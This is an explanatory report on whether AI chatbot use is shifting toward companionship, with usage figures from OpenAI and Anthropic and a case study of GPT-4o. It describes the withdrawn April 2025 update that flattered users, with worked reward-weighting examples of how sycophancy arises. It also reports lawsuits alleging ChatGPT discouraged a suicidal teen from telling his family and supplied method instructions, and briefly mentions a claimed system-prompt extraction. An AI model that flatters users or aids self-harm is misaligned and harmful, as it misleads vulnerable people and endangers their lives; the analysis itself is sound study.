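# The drift of public AI systems toward companionship and entertainment

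## What the claim of a drift says

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Chatbots became a mass product after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By October 2026, ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are general-purpose assistants, which are chatbots offered for any task. Other companies sell companion apps, whose main purpose is an ongoing relationship or role-play with an artificial character. Replika, on the market since 2017, is among the best known.

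People use both kinds of product for work, for comfort and to pass the time. The claim of a drift is that consumer demand pulls public AI systems toward companionship, emotional support and entertainment, and that this changes what developers build, what alignment researchers study and what governments regulate. (Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend.) Stated this way, the claim is too vague to test because it combines several kinds of use and treats changes in users' habits, products and public priorities as a single event.

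### Companion, emotional and entertainment use

Companion use means talking to an AI for company or for the relationship itself. Emotional use is wider and covers any time a person turns to an AI for comfort, support or advice about their own life. Entertainment use covers role-play, games, and pictures or videos that people make for fun.

These terms describe what a person is doing, whichever product they use. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 heavy users, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant. The underlying technology doesn't clearly separate companions from assistants either, since both increasingly run on the same software architectures. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a companion's relational purpose and the settings that serve it still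 set it apart.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define companionship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term that includes personal advice, emotional support and role-play. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) defines it much more narrowly, as the user seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection. It gives advice, coaching, counselling and romantic role-play separate labels. Two researchers could therefore correctly report very different shares of companionship from the same chats.

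The way researchers measure companionship use matters as much. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of the chatbot users surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. When they described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship, which is a much looser test than choosing it as the main reason.

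Three examples show where the borders are and how two large studies of chat records, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, would count each case. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to put each sampled message into one of 24 categories, with the ten preceding messages as context. The GitHub user cipherself (2025) copied the model's instructions into *openai-classifier-prompts*. Anthropic's researchers classified whole conversations and could give each one several labels.

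Suppose a man asks an AI how to word a message to his ex-partner. This is emotional use, because he wants advice about his own life, but it is not companion use, because he wants her company rather than the AI's. OpenAI's scheme, however, classes help with a personal message as writing, and its instructions give an apology email to a boss as an example. It puts "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do" in a different category, relationships and personal reflection. So the man's request for a draft counts as writing, and if he then asks whether his ex-partner is still angry, that message counts as relationships. Anthropic's researchers would probably have labelled the whole exchange interpersonal advice.

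A woman who talks every night with a fictional sea captain played by a chatbot may come back for the story, which is entertainment use, or for the captain, which is companion use. After some months it may well be both. OpenAI's instructions put "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under games and role-play, next to a request for a dungeon master, while a friendly remark about her day would count as chitchat. Anthropic's definition of companionship includes characters that the AI plays, but its researchers excluded role-play with fewer than four messages from the user and fiction that a user only requests and reads. Both companies classified single messages or single conversations, so their counts don't show that she returns every night, which is the best evidence of a relationship.

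The last case is a patient who asks whether to stop taking a medicine. She wants neither company nor entertainment. The nearest category in OpenAI's scheme is health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which also includes questions about doing one's eyebrows, and her message would almost certainly count as unrelated to work. Anthropic's researchers excluded requests for medical information from their study of emotional conversations. But a wrong answer could put her in hospital, so her question is a high-stakes task, one where an error could do serious harm in a person's life or in society. If she asks because the drug leaves her numb and she has nobody to talk to, it is also emotional use.

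Personal use can therefore be high-stakes, so a fall in the share of work messages is weak evidence that people are using AI for trivial things. Many loose arguments about the drift depend on overlooking this.

### How developers make a chatbot

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next word over an enormous body of text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.) As Chatterji and colleagues explain, the resulting model only gives a probability for every possible next word. It has rather narrow uses until further training teaches it to answer.

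Next, the developer fine-tunes the network on example prompts paired with ideal responses written by people or existing models. The developer then uses reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates each one, and adjusts the weights so that responses like the high-rated ones become more likely and responses like the low-rated ones less likely.

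The ratings come from reward signals. One signal may reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, another whether users like it. Some come from a second model that the developer has trained as a grader, and for problems with a known solution a simple check will do. The developer also has to decide how much each signal counts. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

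R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ,

where each r is the score on one signal and each w is its weight.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. A user makes a mistaken statement. Response A corrects it and scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for how much users like it. Response B goes along with the mistake and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and liking 0.2, A scores 0.80 overall and B scores 0.66, so training favours the correction. With equal weights, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.75, so training favours agreement. This happens whenever the weight on correctness is below 0.625, even if nobody at the company wanted a flattering model. The fault is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. It is a practical worry because user approval helped to misdirect the training of one ChatGPT model, GPT-4o,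 in April 2025.

### How companies test and tune the product

In 2025, OpenAI described how it checks a finished model before deciding whether to release it. It tests the model on fixed sets of questions, has staff spend time talking with it, and runs safety tests, including questions about suicide and health, which the company classes as high-stakes. Finally, it runs an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model while others keep the old one. The company compares the two groups by looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two side-by-side responses people prefer, and patterns of use.

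User approval can enter this process twice. A company may use thumbs-up clicks as a reward signal in training, and it may also count them when it decides which model to release. A developer that keeps the clicks out of training still selects for approval if it chooses among candidate models by how much users like them.

Companies also track engagement, or how often and how long people use a product, usually through daily active users and return rates. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks. It does pay attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. That is a reasonable interpretation when someone returns each morning to work on a spreadsheet, but the measure does not distinguish that person from a lonely one who returns each evening to talk.

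Developers can do some tuning without training the model. They send it a system prompt, a text of standing instructions, with every user message, and they can change a chatbot's manner within hours by rewriting that prompt.

### Who pays

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, advertising, sales to businesses, and usage-based APIs, which let other developers' software call the model for a fee, as the main sources of income for a company like OpenAI. Advertising is the newest of these at OpenAI. It reached annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, and it helps fund the free version. The journalist Li Jia (李佳) reported in *ChatGPT广告业务年化营收破10亿美元，OpenAI再添变现引擎* (2026) that the ads go to free users and to subscribers on the cheap Go plan. Anthropic presents the absence of ads as a selling point.

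A developer's incentives depend on how it earns money. Advertisers pay for attention, so longer and more frequent conversations are worth more. With a flat monthly subscription, the developer benefits when customers stay subscribed, but a subscriber who chats for hours costs more to serve and pays no extra. An employer who buys accounts for its staff wants finished work and has little reason to pay for charm. API income is harder to classify, because the paying customer may itself run a companion app. The developer could then earn money from companionship without offering it under its own name.

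Anthropic and OpenAI have described the incentive differently. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) warns that AI systems might exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue, either through their training or through their creators' business incentives. OpenAI argued that its interests match its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term. The disagreement is about whether the things that bring people back are also good for them. They mostly are when someone has a tax question, but this is much less clear when someone wants company at night, and it can't be determined from how often people return.

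### Three claims and their rivals

The claim of a drift contains at least three claims. The first is that a growing share of AI use is for companionship and entertainment. The second is that developers are changing what they sell, and how their models behave, to meet that demand. The third is that these changes shift regulation, alignment work and developers' spending, perhaps away from high-stakes risks.

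Any of these claims could be true without the others. Millions of people might start confiding in an assistant whose developer has changed nothing. A company might build companions for a small minority who use them heavily and pay well, while the overall mix of uses stays the same. A legislature can act in response to a few deaths.

**The claim about use** concerns shares as well as totals. If companion use doubles and all other use doubles too, the mix has not changed. The main rival hypothesis is that personal use is growing but consists mostly of practical matters such as recipes, schoolwork and web searches. Another is that people are doing more of their work with AI outside the chat window. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to specialised coding tools, which would make the remaining chats look more personal even if nobody had become lonelier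 or more playful. It also matters whether existing users are changing their habits or new users want different things.

Telling these apart would require sorting people's use of assistants, companion apps and work tools into the same categories, for the same groups of users, over several years. No single company has such records. The published figures conflict, partly because some researchers counted messages and others collected posts from online forums, where people write about what they find remarkable.

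**The claim about products** depends on what "demand" means. What a person clicks on at midnight may differ from what they would choose on reflection, and thumbs-up data record only the click. A model may start to show relationship-seeking behaviour (conduct that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion or signs of personal interest) because users wanted it. But the company may equally have introduced it to raise engagement and so created the demand, or it may be an accident of training, as in the example of the two responses above. It is also possible that developers mostly resist the demand and train their models to discourage attachment.

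It helps to separate these by checking whether the use came before or after the feature. Researchers can also randomly assign people to warmer and colder versions of a chatbot and see which they prefer and how they fare. The most telling evidence is what a company does when its measures conflict, for instance when a feature increases both how often users return and their emotional reliance, which means depending on an AI for emotional needs to a degree that may displace other people or harm the user. A company that keeps the feature is following demand, while one that withdraws it is at least sometimes following something else, though that may be fear of lawsuits or the cost of running the feature.

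**The claim about priorities** is that attention has moved toward companionship and emotional use and that something else has lost attention as a result. People who make the claim often argue for only one of these parts. The second doesn't follow from the first, because budgets can grow and new work can be added to old. There is direct evidence of some movement, since OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that deeply personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. The same document lists tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons among the company's checks on its most advanced models, and it doesn't indicate that those tests shrank.

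Some of the research may also apply to both companionship and practical uses. A model that flatters lonely users may also flatter a patient who hopes to hear that she can stop taking her medicine, so research on sycophancy is hard to assign to either category. Lawmakers may be responding to particular injuries and lawsuits, which would explain new chatbot laws even if there has been no general shift in what people use AI for.

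Evidence of displacement would be a falling share of staff, computing power or safety tests for severe risks, or a specific evaluation that a developer dropped or postponed to make room for work on companions. In legislatures, it would be bills on severe risks that stalled while chatbot bills took their place on the calendar. Developers publish little of this information. A rising number of papers or laws about companions doesn't show displacement, because it doesn't measure the work left undone.

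## What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

The companies that run chatbots have the best evidence of what people do with them, because they have access to the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used language models to sort large samples of chats, and both found that companionship makes up a small share of them. In one survey, a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. These results are compatible because the companies counted messages and conversations, while the survey counted people.

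### How OpenAI counted

For their 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then labelled each message by topic, by whether it was likely to be part of paid work, and by what the user wanted, without anyone reading the messages. To check this method, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share, and they report a high correlation between the two sets of labels.

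The model classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role-play. The sample is so large that random error in the first figure is only about a hundredth of a percentage point, so the main uncertainty is what the label covers. OpenAI's published instructions for the model list "Im feeling worried" as an example of relationships and personal reflection, but they also list a question about what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary, so the 1.9% includes some planning for occasions. It also leaves out some messages from people in distress, because a request for tips on reducing stress is classified under health and self-care.

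The sampling could also make the figure too low. Because the researchers took one message per conversation, a conversation of two hundred messages counted the same as a conversation of two. They adjusted the sample to match each day's total traffic but describe no adjustment for conversation length. People who talk to ChatGPT for company probably have longer conversations than people who want a recipe, and if so, companionship makes up more than 1.9% of messages.

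The researchers also labelled messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither, which the researchers call "expressing". That last group grew from just under 8% in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025. "Expressing" includes any message without a request. It also makes up 9% of work messages, and many of those are probably remarks such as "thanks, that worked". Some of the growth may come from people who treat ChatGPT as a confidant, and some from people who have become chattier with it.

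The study used another classifier to look for signs of satisfaction in each user's next message. In conversations classed as self-expression, which combines small talk, relationships and role-play, it found more than seven satisfied reactions for every dissatisfied one. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. The difference may have little to do with the quality of the answers, because a programmer soon finds out if code doesn't run, while someone having a chat has no such test. A developer who trained a model on user satisfaction without correcting for this would still be rewarding small talk over code.

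### A smaller share of a much larger total

Chatterji and colleagues combined OpenAI's exact daily message counts with the labelled sample to estimate how many messages were for work.

| Messages per day, in millions | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 238 (53%) | 1,911 (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Related to work | 213 (47%) | 716 (27%) | 3.4 times |
| All | 451 | 2,627 | 5.8 times |

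Work use of ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but other uses grew faster, so work's share of messages fell by 20 percentage points. ChatGPT gained 2,176 million messages a day over that year, and 503 million of them, or 23%, were for work.

If 1.9% of the 2,627 million messages sent each day at the end of June 2025 concerned relationships and personal reflection, that is about 50 million a day, with another 10 million or so for games and role-play. These figures are rough because the percentages are averages over the whole thirteen months. If the share had also been 1.9% a year earlier, the number would have been under 9 million a day. Emotional messages could therefore have grown almost sixfold with no change in the mix of uses. A safety team at OpenAI would have had far more of these conversations to worry about, and could reasonably have felt that ChatGPT was turning into a confidant.

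Chatterji and colleagues also grouped users by when they signed up, and found that most of the fall in the share of work-related messages came from existing users changing their habits. Later arrivals used ChatGPT less for work, but the share of non-work messages rose within every sign-up group and among users of all ages. The earliest users followed the overall trend very closely.

That doesn't quite prove that people's interests changed, because the sample leaves out business plans. Suppose an accountant used her own ChatGPT account for everything in 2024, and her employer then bought accounts for the whole office. Her spreadsheet questions would move to the office account and drop out of the sample, while her questions about dinner would stay. She would look like an established user who had lost interest in work.

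### What the non-work messages are about

"Non-work" includes more than leisure. The classifier judges only whether a message seems to be part of a job, and its instructions give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of one that isn't. Homework normally counts as non-work too, and about a tenth of all messages are requests for tutoring or teaching.

By mid-2025, an estimated 54% to 64% of non-work ChatGPT messages were requests for practical guidance or information, based on percentages from Chatterji and colleagues. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring or a training plan, made up 29% of all messages, and requests for the kind of information people also get from a search engine made up 24%. Work messages were 27% of the total, and 24% of those were practical guidance. That is about 6.5 points of the 29, which leaves 22.5 points for non-work guidance. Writing, practical guidance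 and technical help together made up about 74% of work messages, so information requests were at most 26% of them, or 7 points of the overall total. That leaves between 17 and 24 points for non-work information requests. Together, non-work guidance and information requests account for 39.5 to 46.5 of the 73 non-work points. Writing, pictures and calculations make up much of the remainder.

*India leads global ChatGPT use for coding, data analysis* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports a similar pattern among Indian users. Nearly 35% of their non-work messages sought practical guidance, and around 20% asked for general information.

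Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides some evidence that didn't come through OpenAI. It uses ChatGPT conversations that people in the United States shared with researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, which a language model sorted into 28 subjects. Health and medicine was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten, ahead of work and making images. Its share peaked at about one in eight around five and six in the morning. The participants were volunteers, and people with something to hide may not volunteer. Still, if the biggest personal subject is health, some of the personal use is clearly high-stakes.

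### The figures up to September 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI turned the study into a regular publication, Signals, which uses the same classifier instructions. Its third version, released on 26 October 2026, covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Luis Rijo, who runs the advertising trade site PPC Land, went through all of that version's 24 spreadsheets. The figures below come from Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) and *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026).

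| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the 2025 study. OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample and restated the earlier months, and the restated work share starts several points higher than in the study. The restated series does not show a recovery in work use, although comparing the study's 27% for June 2025 with the 32.2% for September 2026 would suggest one.

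Signals reports shares, not volumes, but the number of work messages has probably risen even though their share fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. The number would have fallen only if total traffic had grown by less than 1.6 times, and Chatterji and colleagues found that it grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025 alone. Unless traffic has shrunk since, people now send at least three times as many work messages from personal accounts as in July 2024. Traffic has very probably kept growing, because ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users and existing users write more as they get used to it. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who had joined since October 2025 were sending 50% more messages a day after six months than when they signed up.

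The collapse of technical help fits the suggestion that programmers have moved to specialised tools, but that can't fully explain the falling work share. Even if every technical message in July 2024 was for work and none was in September 2026, the work share of all other messages would still have fallen from 44% to about 34%. Some of that fall may come from office workers who now write their reports in an employer's account. Writing is the most common work use, and its share has fallen more than any other topic's.

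Images and other media are the clearest sign of growth in entertainment, though the category covers much more than pictures made for fun. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that they were the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The classifier's examples include an astronaut riding a unicorn, slides for a tax law conference, a spreadsheet for mortgage payments and a blind user's request for a description of a photograph. OpenAI's figures don't separate entertainment from practical uses.

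The timing of this growth also bears on whether companies are responding to demand or creating it. Media use jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT better image generation, and then settled at a higher level than before. It rose again after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. People began asking for images in large numbers once the company had built the feature, though they may have wanted them all along.

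Companion use is harder to track over time because Signals combines greetings, relationships and role-play in one topic, self-expression. The four topics in the table account for 62.9% of messages in September 2026, which leaves 37.1% for self-expression, information-seeking and messages that fit no other topic. If information-seeking still makes up roughly 24% of messages, as it did in mid-2025, self-expression makes up at most about 13%, and probably much less. Rijo writes that people use ChatGPT more for chatting than they did two years ago, but a rise in self-expression could come from users who greet ChatGPT before asking a practical question.

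Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) pointed out in February that the shift toward personal use could strengthen OpenAI's advertising business. Rijo reports that about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan and 57.6% on the cheap Go plan were unrelated to work in September 2026, and those are the two plans that carry advertising. OpenAI therefore has a reason to welcome personal use in general, though advertisers presumably value a question about running shoes more than a message about feeling lonely.

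### What the ChatGPT records leave out

Both the 2025 study and Signals cover only accounts that individuals manage for themselves. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, probably understates business and technical use. The work share across all OpenAI products is therefore probably higher than 32.2%. It may also have fallen less steeply, because business accounts and coding agents were spreading over the same period.

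Other omissions probably hide emotional use. The 2025 study left out users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of having their chats used for training, logged-out users, and deleted conversations. Signals also leaves out declared minors and people who opted out, along with deleted accounts. Someone who has told ChatGPT about an affair or suicidal thoughts has more reason than most to delete the conversation or opt out. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large this effect is, but it would have to be very large to raise emotional use from 1.9% to a leading share.

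The records also cover only ChatGPT. They exclude Character.AI and Replika, where people can go if they want a permanent artificial partner. If lonely users left ChatGPT for a companion app, companion use would fall in OpenAI's figures even if AI companionship were growing overall.

### Anthropic's count of emotional conversations

Anthropic analysed about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans using Clio, an automated tool that summarises chats without showing them to anyone. The company excluded requests for stories, blog posts and similar content, then kept the conversations in which people came to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total, which Anthropic calls affective conversations.

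Most of these conversations were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Anthropic noticed that long conversations that began as coaching or counselling sometimes turned into companionship. This would be hard to detect in OpenAI's sample, which includes only one message from each conversation.

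Anthropic says its result agrees with OpenAI's finding for ChatGPT. The two figures are close, but they are based on different definitions. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, a broader category, Anthropic found 6%.

The low figure for romance is also partly Anthropic's doing. The company trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, which it says is why the figure is so small, and it forbids sexually explicit content. People who want an AI lover soon learn to look elsewhere. The count shows how much companionship users get from Claude, but it is little evidence of how much they would accept if Anthropic offered it. It is also a poor guide to what the public wants from AI, since most people come to Claude to work.

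### Why surveys find so many more people

Surveys give far higher numbers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Elon University's May 2026 survey found comparable use among 27% of US internet users.

The 33% and 1.9% figures can both be right because the first is a share of people surveyed and the second is a share of messages. For example, a hypothetical nurse sends ChatGPT forty messages a week, mostly about recipes, her son's homework and the wording of emails. Once a month, after a bad shift, she sends three messages about how she feels, which are fewer than 2% of the roughly 170 she sends that month. If every user were like her, OpenAI would find that under 2% of messages were emotional, and a survey would find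 that everyone had used AI for emotional support in the past year.

The same share of messages can come from very different numbers of people. In July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 1.9% of those were about relationships or personal reflection, that averages one per user every two weeks. All 700 million people could be sending messages at that rate, in which case hardly anyone depends on ChatGPT emotionally. A tenth of them could be sending five a week. Or 1% could be sending seven a day while everyone else sends none, in which case seven million people rely on it heavily. OpenAI's published percentages are consistent with all three situations, which call for quite different responses from a developer or a government.

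The British figures help a little because they include frequency. At most 12% of adults used AI for emotional purposes daily or weekly, and that assumes the two groups don't overlap. At least 21% did so less than once a week, some of them perhaps only once. Emotional use is therefore occasional for most of the 33% who reported any. But 4% of adults every day is a lot of people, and neither a yearly total nor a share of messages distinguishes them from occasional users.

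Surveys also have faults, because people forget and some are embarrassed to admit that they confide in a machine. Respondents can also count any AI product, including companion apps, while OpenAI and Anthropic each counted only use of its own products.

### How therapy came first in a ranking

The best-known evidence for the drift is a 2025 ranking by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders in *Harvard Business Review*, which put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected posts and articles from Reddit, Quora and other sites and labelled them by hand. Chatterji and colleagues, whose figure for such uses was about 2%, think this method probably gave unrepresentative results.

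People are more likely to post on Reddit about a chatbot that talked them through a divorce than about ChatGPT converting 150 miles into kilometres, and others are more likely to reply. The ranking also depends on how a list groups uses. If it combines therapy and companionship but splits office work into emails, summaries, meeting notes and a dozen other categories, the combined category can rank first with a small share of the total.

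The ranking is still some evidence of what people care about. A single conversation on a bad night may matter more to someone than a year of corrected emails, and a message count doesn't capture that difference. But the ranking can't support the claim it is often cited for, that therapy and companionship are the main things people do with AI.

### How far use has moved

The claim that use is drifting toward companionship and entertainment is right in one respect, which is that people increasingly use ChatGPT for things other than work. On personal accounts, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026, and the 2025 study suggests that changing habits among existing users account for much of this. Most of this use is mundane, though, such as advice on cars and skin, help with schoolwork, and questions people would once have typed into a search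 engine. Requests involving pictures have grown quickly, and some unknown part of that growth is entertainment.

A drift toward companionship remains unproven. Companionship accounts for a small share of use on both ChatGPT and Claude, and neither company has published a monthly series for it. The number of such conversations has almost certainly grown severalfold because ChatGPT has, which is enough to create problems for developers and lawmakers even if their share has not changed. OpenAI could settle much of the question with data it already has. Its classifier labels relationships and role-play separately before the Signals files merge them with small talk, so the company could publish monthly figures for those two labels, including the number of people having those conversations.

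## GPT-4o: a model tuned to what users liked

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users' preferences changing the chatbot itself, an effect the usage records don't measure. It was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025, and OpenAI trained it partly on what people liked. In April 2025 an update made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The next ten months are harder to interpret because OpenAI sometimes gave in to users' demands and sometimes resisted them.

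### User approval before the April update

Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers to the same question and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on those choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People who had worked on the training described it to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The method scores the chatbot's replies with a model that predicts which answer users will pick.

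Pre-release versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way improved little on its science and reasoning tests but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. Some of what voters liked may have been real quality that the tests missed, such as clear explanations, but a model could evidently please people much more without improving much at science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so popular with users.

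OpenAI also tracked how often people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them the company began tracking hourly, daily and weekly use in early 2023, and that some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure.

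### The release and withdrawal of HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI said that some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but that sycophancy had not come up explicitly in hands-on testing. Three employees told the *Times*, however, that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.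 If they are right, part of the company had identified the problem before the release, and the failure was more one of judgement than of detection.

OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI also didn't consider research on emotional reliance when deciding on releases. In late 2024, it and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappiness may cause heavy use as well as result from it. The managers who decided on HH therefore had to weigh good A/B test figures against a few experts' impressions, and they relied on the figures.

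OpenAI finished rolling out HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about its flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

### How small changes can add up to flattery

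OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and others concerned ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Another invented example shows how changes that are harmless singly can do this together. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval and the rest of the weight goes to quality, the totals are

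frank = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | frankness |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | frankness |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | flattery |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | flattery |

Flattery outscores the frank reply once the weight passes one third. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two teams each make a change that raises it by 0.1. Each team tests its own change alone, at a weight of 0.3, and finds that the frank reply scores higher. With both changes the weight is 0.4, and flattery scores higher by 0.04. That margin is small, but training repeatedly rewards the same kind of reply, so a slight preference can become a strong habit.

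The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which instructed the model to match the user's "vibe". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. But OpenAI restored the old model after rewriting the prompt, so it evidently thought the training was at fault too.

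OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The version OpenAI went back to, GG, had some of the same fault. OpenAI had released it in late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT therefore still flattered users that spring and summer, though less than before the rollback.

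### The Raine case and other alleged harms

Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began writing to it about suicide, and in April he took his own life. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and near the end it gave him instructions for a method. These conversations began well before OpenAI released HH, the April update, so it can't have caused them to begin.

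His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but let them continue because the company put engagement and session length ahead of their son's safety.

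OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that Adam broke the terms of use and ignored more than 100 warnings to seek help, according to *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuits Over ChatGPT’s Safety Failures*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. After the parents sued, though, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, the kind that attached users have.

By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI designed it to favour emotional intimacy over safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules of product liability. One suit concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026,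 two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the allegations no longer concern that model alone. Eight state attorneys general have also sued the company, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

Some of the alleged harm involves high-stakes personal use that has little to do with companionship. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

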